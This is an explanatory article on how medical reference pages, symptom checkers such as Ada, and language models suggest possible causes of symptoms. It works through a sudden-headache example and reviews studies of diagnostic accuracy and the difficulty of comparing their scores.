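# Whether language models suggest better diagnoses than symptom checkers and medical reference sites

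## How reference pages, symptom checkers and language models arrive at possible causes

People with a new symptom often look for its cause online before they see a doctor, and some do so instead of seeing one. They can use three kinds of tool. A reference page is an edited article about a symptom or disease, written for a general audience. The UK's National Health Service (NHS), the Mayo Clinic in the United States and the company WebMD publish large collections of these pages. A symptom checker is a website or app that asks set questions about symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on urgency, or both. WebMD has one, and the Berlin company Ada Health makes another that is widely used. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program that chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, is trained on very large amounts of text to continue text.

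Reference pages, symptom checkers and language models all have large audiences. The NHS counts more than 50 million visits to its website every month. Symptom checkers have more than 15 million users a month, according to *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* (Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues, 2024). Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because the NHS figure counts visits rather than people and some of the questions put to ChatGPT may not be about symptoms.

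The differences between the tools are easiest to see with a single complaint, such as that of a 45-year-old woman who lifts a heavy suitcase and within seconds has the worst headache of her life. Most headaches are harmless, but hers might come from a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space between the brain and the skull, most often from a burst bulge in an artery (an aneurysm). This is life-threatening, and she should call an ambulance before she reads anything. The article *Other primary headaches* explains that the useful clue in diagnosing such a headache is how fast the pain climbs from nothing to its maximum, in seconds or minutes, and not how severe it is. Doctors call a headache that starts this way a thunderclap headache.

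### What the tools have to produce, and how researchers score it

A doctor who heard her story would form a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually in order of likelihood. The list would include migraine and the haemorrhage. To score a tool that produces such a list, researchers compare its suggestions with a reference diagnosis, which they treat as the correct answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the tool lists the correct condition first, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which the condition is among the first three. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, Fraser, Crossland and colleagues (2023) used the emergency doctor's final diagnosis as the reference. A 2018 version of Ada's checker listed that diagnosis first in 9 of 30 cases (a top-1 accuracy of 30%) and among the first three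 in 19 (a top-3 accuracy of 63%).

The marking takes some judgement. One patient in that study had a final diagnosis of "acute bilateral back pain". The researchers accepted "lumbar strain" as a match but rejected a herniated disc because it was more specific than the doctor's diagnosis. Fewer than a quarter of the matches needed discussion, but in a set of 30 cases, each disputed case changes the score by more than three percentage points.

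Most tests use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients, rather than real patients. Hammoud and colleagues wrote 400 of them from medical websites and exam-preparation material. Each gives the patient's age and sex, up to three main complaints, the history of the illness, which findings are present and which are absent, basic examination findings, earlier illnesses, family history, and the diagnoses that count as correct. The team kept a vignette only if at least five of seven outside doctors accepted it. The absent findings are included because a symptom checker will ask about them. If the vignette doesn't mention neck stiffness, for example, the person entering the case has to guess.

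Many tools also give triage advice, which covers how urgently to seek care and where. Triage advice is unsafe when it recommends less urgent care than the case requires. A tool can get the triage right and the cause wrong, as would happen on the first page the woman with the headache opened.

### Reference pages and the search that leads to them

Suppose she types "bad headache" into a search engine and opens the NHS's *Headaches* page. It lists nine entries under common causes, including colds and flu, stress, alcohol, bad posture, missed meals and too many painkillers, and does not say which are most likely. A line below adds that migraine and cluster headache can sometimes cause severe headaches. The page also says to call 999 for a headache that "started suddenly and is extremely painful", which describes hers. That is correct triage advice, but the page never mentions brain haemorrhage,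 the cause the advice is about.

With different search words she might reach the Mayo Clinic's *Thunderclap headaches* page. It lists nine causes, starting with subarachnoid haemorrhage and including a torn artery lining, a blood clot in the brain, meningitis and stroke. Only one sentence mentions that some thunderclap headaches have no obvious cause. The page doesn't give the likelihood of any cause, so a frightened reader could easily conclude that she must have one of the nine.

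In *Sudden severe headache in the emergency department*, Sjulstad, Brekke and colleagues reviewed the records of 588 awake and alert patients admitted to a Norwegian hospital with such a headache between 2008 and 2020. About a fifth (20.2%) had a headache with an underlying cause, including 9.9% of all patients who had a subarachnoid haemorrhage. More than half (57.5%) received only an unspecific headache diagnosis. Half of the group had a thunderclap headache in the strict sense, so the share with a dangerous cause may be different for the narrower group that the Mayo Clinic's page describes, though it would still be far from 100%.

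The editors have to write one text for every reader, and they cannot know whether this reader is 25 or 70, or whether her pain took a second or an afternoon to build. They file the text under a symptom or a disease because those are the words people look up. A disease page starts with the disease and lists its symptoms. The NHS's *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* page, for instance, lists the sudden headache, a stiff neck, vomiting, sensitivity to light, seizures and confusion. This is useful to someone who already knows the name of the disease. The woman has to reason from symptoms to cause, and some of those symptoms, such as vomiting and sensitivity to light, fit a migraine just as well. To choose between the two, she would need to know how common each disease is and how often each one produces her symptoms. The page gives only the word "rare" and a list of symptoms without frequencies.

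A good reference page offers text that a qualified person has checked. Under the NHS's *Content policy*, staff draw on sources such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for British doctors. One member of the internal clinical team must approve all clinical information, and two must approve new pages and major changes. Editors review every page at least every three years, and they last reviewed the one on headaches in April 2024. The government pays for the site, which carries no advertising. Other publishers get some of their income from advertising and sponsorship. The *Editorial policy* of Patient, a British reference site, gives the editorial team the final say on content, whoever is paying. The NHS's *Standard for creating health content*, written for any organisation that produces health information, calls for clinical approval, a planned review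 cycle and openness about adverts.

That checking covers the text of a page, but the reader and the search engine still determine which page gets read. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the words of the query and by signs of quality and popularity. None of these measures how likely this particular reader is to have the disease. A page about brain tumours can rank high for "headache" because many people write about brain tumours, link to such pages and click on them. Readers can easily mistake the first result for the most likely diagnosis. Hammoud and colleagues object that web search leaves people to sift through material of all kinds and make the medical judgements themselves. Their description is fair, though they all work for Avey, a company in Qatar that sells a symptom checker, and so have an interest in the comparison.

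### Symptom checkers: rules and probabilities

A symptom checker works out possible causes from symptoms so the user doesn't have to. According to Fraser and colleagues, such programs have existed for more than 50 years, but they were at first for doctors, and patients have used them directly and unsupervised only in the last decade or so.

The simplest symptom checkers follow rules that experts write by hand. A decision tree for headache might begin with "Did the pain start suddenly?" and send patients who answer yes to the emergency department and the rest to a question about fever. A similar method is to score the answers with points, as Rheport, an online platform for rheumatology, does according to *Accuracy, patient-perceived usability, and acceptance of two symptom checkers (Ada and Rheport)*. Every patient fills in the same questionnaire, the program adds up the weighted answers,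 and a total of 1.0 or more counts as a probable inflammatory rheumatic disease. Clinics use the result to decide whom to see first.

One advantage of rules is that a doctor can read them and find mistakes. They suit a narrow question like Rheport's. For an open-ended complaint, a decision tree needs more branches with every disease and question added, and it has no natural way to handle a patient who is unsure of an answer or whose symptoms suggest two different causes.

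Ada's checker uses probabilities instead. A new user enters age, sex and a few existing conditions, then the main complaint, and then answers a series of questions in a chat window. At the end, the checker gives one to five "condition suggestions" and a recommendation on urgency, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*. *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment and Advice* (Miller, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include Ada employees, describes how the checker produces these suggestions. Doctors build a knowledge base from the medical literature, with a model of each disease and its symptoms. Population statistics supply the starting probability of each disease. From these the program defines a Bayesian network, a graph whose points stand for diseases, symptoms and risk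 factors and whose links carry the probabilities that connect them.

The arithmetic inside such a network is Bayes' theorem. The probability of a cause after an answer is proportional to its probability before the answer, multiplied by the chance that someone with that cause would give that answer:

P(cause | answer) = P(cause) × P(answer | cause) ÷ P(answer)

Here P(answer) is the sum of the products for all the causes, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. The following example uses invented numbers and only three causes. From "headache" alone, the program gives migraine a probability of 70%, tension headache 29.5% and brain haemorrhage 0.5%. The woman then answers yes when asked whether the pain started suddenly.

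| Cause | Before | Chance of sudden onset with this cause | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 70% | 2% | 0.0140 | about 72% |
| Tension headache | 29.5% | 0.5% | 0.0015 | about 8% |
| Brain haemorrhage | 0.5% | 80% | 0.0040 | about 20% |

One answer has raised the probability of a haemorrhage from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 5. Migraine rarely begins this way, but it still ranks first because it is so much more common. The program uses the last column as its starting point for the next answer. If she also reports a stiff neck, and if half of people with a haemorrhage have one compared with a tenth of people with either of the other two conditions (these figures are also invented), the probabilities become roughly 39%, 4% and 56%, and the haemorrhage moves to the top. This second step assumes that, among people with the same condition, a stiff neck is equally likely whether or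 not the onset was sudden. If two symptoms tend to occur together for some other reason, the network needs an extra link to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities in the first column. Among the Norwegian patients studied by Sjulstad and colleagues, the share with a subarachnoid haemorrhage was about half the invented 20%, even though these patients were ill enough to go to hospital. A checker used at home needs different starting probabilities from one used in an emergency waiting room.

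Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, tested Ada DX, a research prototype for doctors that gave two lists of possible diseases for each patient. One list ranked diseases by probability, taking into account how common each disease is. The other ranked them by "fit", meaning how well the symptoms matched the disease, however rare it was. With the invented figures for sudden onset alone, migraine would top the probability list and the haemorrhage would top the fit list. Ronicke and colleagues used the fit list to look for early hints of rare diseases, reasoning that a rare disease is seldom the most probable one before specific tests. Top-1 accuracy favours the probability list, but the fit list may be more useful for a patient with a dangerous rare disease.

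### How a symptom checker picks its next question

Users will answer only a limited number of questions, so a symptom checker has to choose which ones to ask. Miller and colleagues state that Ada uses "information-theoretical methods" to choose and aims to ask enough questions to identify conditions without tiring the user. According to Hammoud and colleagues, Avey's program predicts how much each symptom it hasn't yet asked about would affect its current hypothesis, then asks about the one with the largest predicted effect.

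The usual measure of uncertainty in information theory is entropy. To calculate it for a list of possible causes, the program multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds the results and changes the sign. Entropy is zero when one cause is certain and grows as the probabilities become more equal. The invented starting list has an entropy of about 0.92 bits. For every possible question, the program calculates the entropy after a yes and after a no, averages the two according to how likely each answer is, and subtracts the average from 0.92. The difference is the expected information gain, and the program asks the question with the largest gain.

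With the invented numbers, asking whether a headache started suddenly has an expected gain of only 0.02 bits, because about 2% of people with a headache would say yes and the answer usually changes very little. Now suppose that 80% of people with migraine, 10% with tension headache and 50% with a haemorrhage would say yes to "Does light bother you?" This question separates the two common causes well, so its expected gain is 0.33 bits. A program that chose questions by expected gain alone would ask about light first and might never ask about sudden onset, so it could miss a haemorrhage. Designers can correct for this by giving extra weight to missed emergencies or by making certain questions compulsory. The phrase "information-theoretical methods" doesn't make clear whether Ada's designers did either. In any case, the choice of questions reflects a decision about which mistakes matter, which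 users cannot see in the chat window.

Real networks are also very large. A patient can have more than one disease, and n diseases that are each present or absent give 2 to the power of n combinations. According to Ada Health's *Check your symptoms now*, Ada covers 3,600 conditions and more than 10,000 symptoms. No computer can add up that many combinations, so Ada's engine uses approximate inference. Miller and colleagues report that the company runs the engine on several thousand of its own test cases. It also tests each update on hundreds more cases by outside doctors, which it keeps from the staff who maintain the knowledge base.

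The knowledge base also limits what a user can report. When Ronicke and colleagues entered old patient files into Ada DX, they had to skip any finding the program had no entry for, and they added missing diseases to it during the study. WebMD's checker looks similar from the user's side. The user types in symptoms, medical history and medications and receives an ordered list of conditions, according to *WebMD's revamped Symptom Checker features 3 times more symptoms, potential conditions*, a Becker's Hospital Review report on the checker's 2018 redesign.

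### Language models: text in, text out

The woman can tell a chatbot in her own words that the headache came on within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, that her father had an aneurysm, that she takes a blood thinner, and that this feels nothing like the migraines she has had since school. Some of these details matter a good deal. According to the NHS page, these bleeds may be more likely while someone is lifting something heavy, and aneurysms may be more likely in people with relatives who have them. A symptom checker can use such details only if its builders provided a place for them, whereas a language model accepts any of them in any order. But details she doesn't think to mention are left out unless the chatbot asks about them.

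A language model gains the ability to respond to all this by training on text. A developer first cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, receives a stretch of the text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable, and repeats this with more text. According to Fraser and colleagues, GPT-3, a predecessor of the early ChatGPT models, was trained on 570 gigabytes of text from the internet. Collections this large include health pages, textbooks, open-access case reports and many forum posts by worried people. The NHS shares its pages with more than 2,000 organisations, including large technology companies, so the same paragraphs on headache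 appear in many places on the web.

After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore have people compare or grade sample answers, then tune the model to make the kind of answer the raters prefer more likely. Fraser and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had reported whether ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0 had gone through such tuning specifically for medicine. The choice of raters matters because someone without medical training can judge whether an answer is clear and kind, but will often miss that one of the listed conditions makes no sense.

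Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. The program sends a query to a search engine and copies text from some of the results into the model's input, and the model uses that text to write its answer. This can bring in guidelines published after the model was trained, and it gives the user links to check. However, a poor query or a poor page can lead to a poor answer that still reads fluently.

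When the woman sends her message, the model generates a reply token by token. "Subarachnoid haemorrhage" is a likely continuation because the term often appears near descriptions like hers in the training text. The model assigns probabilities to tokens and doesn't look up a table in which migraine has 70% and haemorrhage 0.5%. Its parameters implicitly contain something like medical base rates, since the training text includes many sentences on how common diseases are, but that text is a skewed sample of illness. Doctors publish case reports about remarkable patients, and few people write up an ordinary tension headache. Current models often write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, and a user can ask for a calculation like the one above. The starting figures in that calculation will also be generated text, unless the model has found them in a source.

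This makes a chatbot's list harder to check. Ada DX drew lines on the screen to show the doctor how much each symptom had counted towards each disease. A chatbot will explain its list on request, often very well, but it writes the explanation in the same way as the list, and the explanation may not match the computation that put migraine above haemorrhage.

The wording of a question can change a language model's answer because the model computes each next token from every word of the message, including words that carry no medical information. In 2023, Fraser and colleagues found that when they gave ChatGPT 4.0 a patient's symptoms and added "what is the diagnosis", the list of possible causes was often narrower than when they entered the symptoms alone. They did not see the effect with version 3.5. The added question seems to have worked as a request for one answer. That is a reasonable way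 to read it, but a patient would probably not expect to lose possible causes by asking for the diagnosis. A Bayesian network, by contrast, gives the same list whenever the same symptoms are entered.

Chatbots also usually pick each token at random, roughly in proportion to its probability, so two people who send identical messages can receive different lists of possible causes. Researchers are still measuring how much this matters. In *Studie* (2026), an interview published in October by the German health insurer AOK, the psychologist and medical informatician Marvin Kopka discussed tests of several ChatGPT versions for accuracy and consistency on health questions, and warned of shortcomings in the answers.

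### Tools that now combine the methods

As of late 2026, many products combine these methods. Someone who types "sudden severe headache" into a large search engine will often see a summary written by a language model above the links. A person who meant to read reference pages may therefore read only the summary.

Symptom checkers have also added language models. Ada Health describes how its American website uses them in its terms of use, dated November 2025. In some versions, the user describes the symptoms in a text box, and a language model turns the description into a list of symptoms, which the user can correct. The probabilistic network then produces its list of conditions as before. The program gives the symptoms and that list to a different language model and instructs it to pick the most appropriate conditions from the list as a "second opinion". It then merges the two lists into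 one with up to five conditions.

The company now has a European patent on this design. In its announcement, Ada Health (2026) claims that the combination improves relative accuracy by more than 7%, which would raise a checker from 60 correct cases out of 100 to about 64. The announcement also describes the language model and the network as assessing symptoms independently. That is hard to reconcile with the terms of use, which only let the model choose from the network's list. The model could then reorder or shorten the list, but it couldn't add a haemorrhage that the network had missed. Ada Health may intend this limit, since it thinks the network should still determine the result.

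Ada also offers a separate chatbot for general health questions, in which a language model gathers material from sources the company has selected. Other makers of symptom checkers are also moving toward chatbots, but more cautiously. Infermedica, which makes the checker Symptomate, has been testing a conversational version but sends people who want an assessment to the standard one. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026) reports Google research on a language model that conducts the symptom interview itself.

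Chatbot companies are building health products. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which has access to the user's health information, in January 2026 and began releasing it to adults in the United States on 23 July. The model could then receive a user's age and past illnesses, which Ada collects at the start, without anyone typing them in. In November Apple announced an iPhone app that answers medical questions with AI, according to Ubergizmo's *New Apple Health App Uses AI To Answer Medical Questions* (2026).

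A product's name is therefore a poor guide to what a study tested. In 2023 Fraser and colleagues tried to re-enter their first 20 cases, which patients had recorded with Ada's 2018 version, into that summer's version. The newer version included so many different questions, especially about symptoms the patients did not have, that the old answers no longer fitted, and the researchers gave up the comparison. They wrote at the time that Ada did not rely on machine learning, but two years later its American website used a language model to choose among the suggestions.

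## The case for language models

Supporters of chatbots argue that a language model, given a full description of a patient, names the right condition more often than symptom checkers have. They add that users can describe the problem in their own words, that a model can suggest a rare disease that nobody has entered in a knowledge base, and that each new release does better than the last.

Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues at Harvard set out much of this case in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. In an essay for the health news site STAT, which also ran as Word & Brown's *ChatGPT-Assisted Diagnosis* (2023), they called ChatGPT's results "a substantial step forward from using Google search or online symptom checkers". They thought such tools could be particularly helpful to people who have uncommon conditions or can't easily see a doctor. They also expected people to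 use chatbots often because chatbots can hold a conversation.

### ChatGPT on 45 cases from an audit of symptom checkers

The essay used 45 vignettes from the group's 2015 audit of 23 symptom checkers. A third of the patients needed emergency care, a third needed a doctor less urgently, and a third could look after themselves. On average, the symptom checkers listed the right diagnosis among their first three suggestions 51% of the time, compared with 84% for doctors who read the same vignettes.

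The team rewrote each case for ChatGPT as a patient or relative might tell it, removed laboratory and scan results, and asked what was likely causing the symptoms. ChatGPT named the right condition among its first three in 39 of the 45 cases (87%). Most of the replies came from the version of 15 December 2022, according to the essay's appendix, *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, which prints the cases and answers.

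In one successful case, a 48-year-old woman had become confused and drowsy after taking extra acetaminophen (paracetamol) for back pain. The original vignette mentioned that the whites of her eyes were yellow, a sign of liver trouble that her husband could have seen. The rewritten version left this out, but ChatGPT still suggested an overdose that could damage the liver.

ChatGPT did worse with a 4-year-old boy who had a week of stomach pain and bloody diarrhoea after eating a hamburger at a county fair. It suggested only an infection from contaminated food. The correct diagnosis was haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a complication of some gut infections in which red blood cells break up and the kidneys can fail. The original case mentioned mild anaemia, but the rewriting had again removed a clue.

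The team marked ChatGPT's answers fairly generously. ChatGPT replied in paragraphs, so the team had to decide which diagnoses counted as its first three suggestions. For a man with kidney stones, it named five possibilities in one sentence, with kidney stones second, and the team marked the answer correct. For a woman whose asthma had flared up, it suggested a cold or flu that was making the asthma worse, and the team accepted that too. Most doctors would probably agree with both decisions, but a stricter marker could have marked a few more cases wrong.

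Mehrotra and colleagues cautioned that they had used only 45 cases, of the kind that examiners set for medical students and junior doctors, and that real people may describe their symptoms differently. They also found that "What's wrong with me" and "What is most likely causing my symptoms" drew different answers, a sensitivity to wording that Fraser and colleagues also saw in ChatGPT 4.0.

The essay also makes an early version of the argument that language models are improving rapidly. An older version of ChatGPT had scored 82% on the same 45 vignettes, and the team took the rise to 87% as a sign that updates were helping. The difference is two cases, which is too small to show a trend.

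*The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* describes a 2023 test on 45 vignettes with a stricter rule, under which only the first diagnosis counted. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, got 44 right and the physicians got 41, a gap that could easily be chance. In some of their errors, the physicians diagnosed a more serious condition than the patient had. They mistook recurrent mouth ulcers for Behçet's disease, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, and constipation for a bowel that had folded into itself.

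### 48 shorter cases, from GPT-3 to the models of 2025

Levine and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Mehrotra's, wrote a different set of 48 vignettes. Each has fewer than 50 words and suits a reader about twelve years old. They cover common conditions such as viral illness and severe ones such as heart attack, but no very obscure cases. The researchers had already shown them to 5,000 American adults, who each read one, searched the web and named the three most likely diagnoses. Twenty-one primary care doctors did the same without searching.

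The researchers then tried GPT-3 and published the results as a preprint on 1 February 2023, according to Harvard Chan School's *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*. GPT-3 could only continue text, so they gave it one solved case as an example, followed by the case to be solved. They repeated this with each of the other 47 cases as the example and counted which diagnoses came up most often. An ordinary user would not do this. The right answer was among the top three in 42 of 48 cases (88%), compared with 54% for the public and 96% for the doctors. GPT-3 was weaker on the emergencies, scoring 75% to the doctors' 94%.

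Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024), in *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same cases to three leading models of that year. They told each model to propose diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, then reflect on that reasoning and rank the three most likely diagnoses.

| Who or what answered the 48 cases | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in first three |
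|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, after a web search | – | 54% |
| Primary care doctors | – | 96% |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 88% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 94% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 98% |

This is much better evidence of improvement than two extra cases out of 45. The comparison also depends heavily on the scoring rule. The three newer models are practically equal in top-3 accuracy, but Gemini 1.5 Pro put the right condition first in only 34 cases, three more than GPT-3. That may not matter to a person who reads the whole list, but someone who stops at the first suggestion would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time with Gemini and about one time in twenty with the other two.

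The test had also become too easy to measure further progress. When Sorich and colleagues let the three models read each other's answers, revise their own and vote, the group ranked the right diagnosis first in 47 of the 48 cases, so a later system could improve on it by only one case. Even a model that gets all 48 right may still make mistakes, since one with a true error rate of 6% would have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score.

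In the first half of March 2025, researchers tested eight systems, including ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2, on the same 48 cases. They asked for the single most likely diagnosis, and the strongest systems came close to the doctors' earlier results. Showing the models the other 47 cases with their answers first raised accuracy a little. The systems repeatedly attributed a bowel complaint to infectious gastroenteritis when the right answer was a disease of the blood and kidneys, which sounds very much like the case of the boy with the hamburger.

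All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the results from before 2025 are useful mainly as history. Sorich and colleagues warned that a journal article can be out of date by the day it appears. Supporters of chatbots can fairly say that the published scores probably understate how well a current model would do on the same text.

### Why scores from separate studies are hard to compare

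The tests on the 48 cases compared language models with doctors and with people who searched the web, but none included a symptom checker. The claim that models beat symptom checkers therefore depends on the older set of 45 cases, on which a chatbot from December 2022 scored 87% and symptom checkers that the team had tested more than seven years earlier scored 51%.

Different people also marked the answers. The doctors' scores show how large this problem is, because they should not depend on progress in AI. Doctors scored 84% with three guesses in the results that Mehrotra and colleagues quote, but 91% with a single guess in the GPT-4 test. Having fewer guesses would not raise their score, so the seven-point difference must come from which doctors took part, how the cases were written or how strictly the answers were marked. That difference is larger than the gap between ChatGPT and the doctors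 in the 2023 essay.

The length of the list also affects a tool's top-3 score. A researcher can instruct a language model to name exactly three conditions, which gives it three chances of a match, while Ada's symptom checker may suggest only one. A chatbot that answers in prose may mention six conditions, and the marker has to decide which ones count as the first three.

Language models may have seen the test cases during training. Mehrotra and colleagues published all 45 of their vignettes with the correct diagnoses, and Sorich and colleagues describe the 48 as publicly available. A model trained on a case and its answer may repeat that answer from memory, which would not show how well it handles a new patient's symptoms. Engineers at OpenAI confirmed to Levine and colleagues that GPT-3's training data contained none of the 48 cases, but this covers only one model, from 2020. Rewording a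 case gives some protection, though a model can still match a paraphrase to the original. The sure remedy is to write new cases and keep them off the web until the test is over.

Even so, at least part of the advantage is probably real, since strict marking alone would be unlikely to remove a lead of 36 percentage points. But the exact size of the lead is not very informative.

### The average of 52%

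Critics of chatbots can cite *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 83 studies and found an overall diagnostic accuracy of only 52.1%, about what the symptom checkers scored in 2015.

The likeness is a coincidence, because the average from Takita and colleagues mostly describes models from 2022 and 2023. They included studies published up to June 2024. GPT-4 appears in 54 of the studies and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 40. GPT-4o, which got 47 of 48 cases right in a study by Sorich and colleagues, appears in two, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one.

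The tasks were also very different from answering a person's question about a headache. Only 27 of the 83 studies concerned general medicine. Sixteen were in radiology and eleven in ophthalmology, and some tested whether a model could read images. Doctors found such cases difficult too. In studies that tested both doctors and models, doctors who weren't experts in the field did about as well as the models, and experts did better than the models by 15.8 percentage points. The GPT-3 test by Levine and colleagues is one of the 83 studies, so its 88% result is included in the average.

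Takita and colleagues rated 63 of the 83 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or the models' training data were not public. They also found signs of publication bias. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that the meta-analysis could not account for how researchers had phrased their questions, because most of the studies did not report this in a standard way. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies with 4,762 cases, also found a high risk of bias in most of them, mainly because they used cases whose diagnosis was already known.

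The 52.1% figure is a poor estimate of what a chatbot can do now. But it is a good reason not to treat 98% on short, typical cases as a general accuracy rate, because models of the same generation can score very differently on different cases.

### Stronger systems and harder cases

Newer studies test language models on problems that doctors find hard. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published six experiments with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *Science*. One used the records of 76 real emergency patients. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a case in which the model found a history of lupus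 in a patient's records. Lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, turned out to explain the symptoms.

On Substack, allenlimd objected in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that five of the six experiments compared the model with doctors whom other graders had scored earlier, on different cases. The exception was the emergency experiment, where the model did better than the doctors when patients first arrived and little was known about them. By the time of admission, with the full workup available, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for home use, where information is also limited, although the model was reading notes by hospital staff, which a person at home doesn't have.

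Microsoft has reported the most striking scores. Its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is a program that has one or more language models play a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the work, describes a test that turns 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The system or doctor being tested doesn't get the full case description at the start and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on an answer.

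*Science* published the final paper on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI presented it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the 304 cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians working alone found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

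The system usually found the unusual diseases that fill the journal's cases, so there is little doubt that current models cover rare conditions. The study is also the clearest evidence for the argument from improvement, because the researchers changed only the model, keeping the cases and the program the same. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the gain came from stronger models rather than from Microsoft's panel. In the 2025 version, the panel still added an average of 11 percentage points to the scores of several companies' models. Its benefit on emergency cases was limited, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026).

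The MAI-DxO results are much weaker evidence about diagnosing a person with a phone and a new symptom. Microsoft tested the system on doctors' cases, in a simulation where it could order a test and read the result a moment later. Someone at home can't order a blood count or a scan, and many rare diseases look like common ones until a test distinguishes them. The comparison with physicians also favors the system more than it appears to, because a general doctor would normally send such a patient to a specialist, and the study included no specialist teams. The study did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will use the system directly while physicians assess them independently, but it has given no start date.

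### The missing test of current models against symptom checkers

No study published in 2026 appears to test current language models and consumer symptom checkers on the same cases. The recent tests each leave out one or the other. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* tested three language models, two of them specialised medical products, but no symptom checkers. In August 2025, the researchers entered 60 vignettes, some of rare diseases, and gave the models only age, sex and what a patient could report, which is close to what a symptom checker receives.

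*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 urological emergencies or near-emergencies. It focused mainly on urgency and did not include a symptom checker. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that a study of 21 models in *JAMA Network Open* found high accuracy on final diagnoses but poorer lists of possible causes.

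Researchers who study self-diagnosis tools are less impressed by the older comparisons than Mehrotra and colleagues were. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, from February 2026, says ChatGPT has been moderately accurate at self-diagnosis compared with other applications. The paper examines whether successive versions give better advice on seeking care, so it doesn't show whether their lists of causes have improved.

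The figures for symptom checkers also have problems. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, write that most evaluations have followed a decade-old method that had no quality control. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, acknowledge that the accuracy found so far is limited, but fault the studies for small samples, unsuitable reference diagnoses and the wrong setting. Direct comparisons still have to come from studies such as the one by Fraser and colleagues, which tested ChatGPT versions from 2023. The 51% figure from 2015 may no longer describe what a good symptom checker can do.

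## The case for symptom checkers

Supporters of symptom checkers argue that a tool built for one job does things a general chatbot doesn't do reliably. It asks about symptoms the user would not think to mention, and it gives the same result for the same answers. It is also a well-defined product, which researchers can test and regulators can supervise as a medical device. Many supporters add that it gives safer advice on how urgently to seek care.

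The woman with the sudden headache might not mention her stiff neck to a chatbot because she assumes she strained it lifting the suitcase. A symptom checker can ask about it directly, and there is some evidence that asking more questions helps. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021) tested 12 symptom checkers on 50 vignettes in February and March 2020. The average number of questions a tool asked statistically accounted for about 71% of the variation in how often its first suggestion was correct, but only 31% of the variation in how often the correct diagnosis was among its first five. The most accurate tool asked 46 questions on average and took a little over three and a half minutes. The least accurate asked nine or ten, took 38 seconds and never asked for age or sex. The correlation doesn't prove that asking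 more questions made the tools more accurate, because a company that writes more questions may also have better medical data.

Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* that symptom checkers have the advantage of consistency. Several of them work for Platform24, the Swedish company that makes the checker they tested. They compare it with telephone advice from nurses, and cite a study of malpractice claims in which the main errors were failing to follow the decision protocol and failing to listen to the caller. They write that a program with fixed rules never skips a question and that "the same input will always render the same output". The argument applies at least as well to a comparison with chatbots, which pick their words partly at random and so can answer the same input differently.

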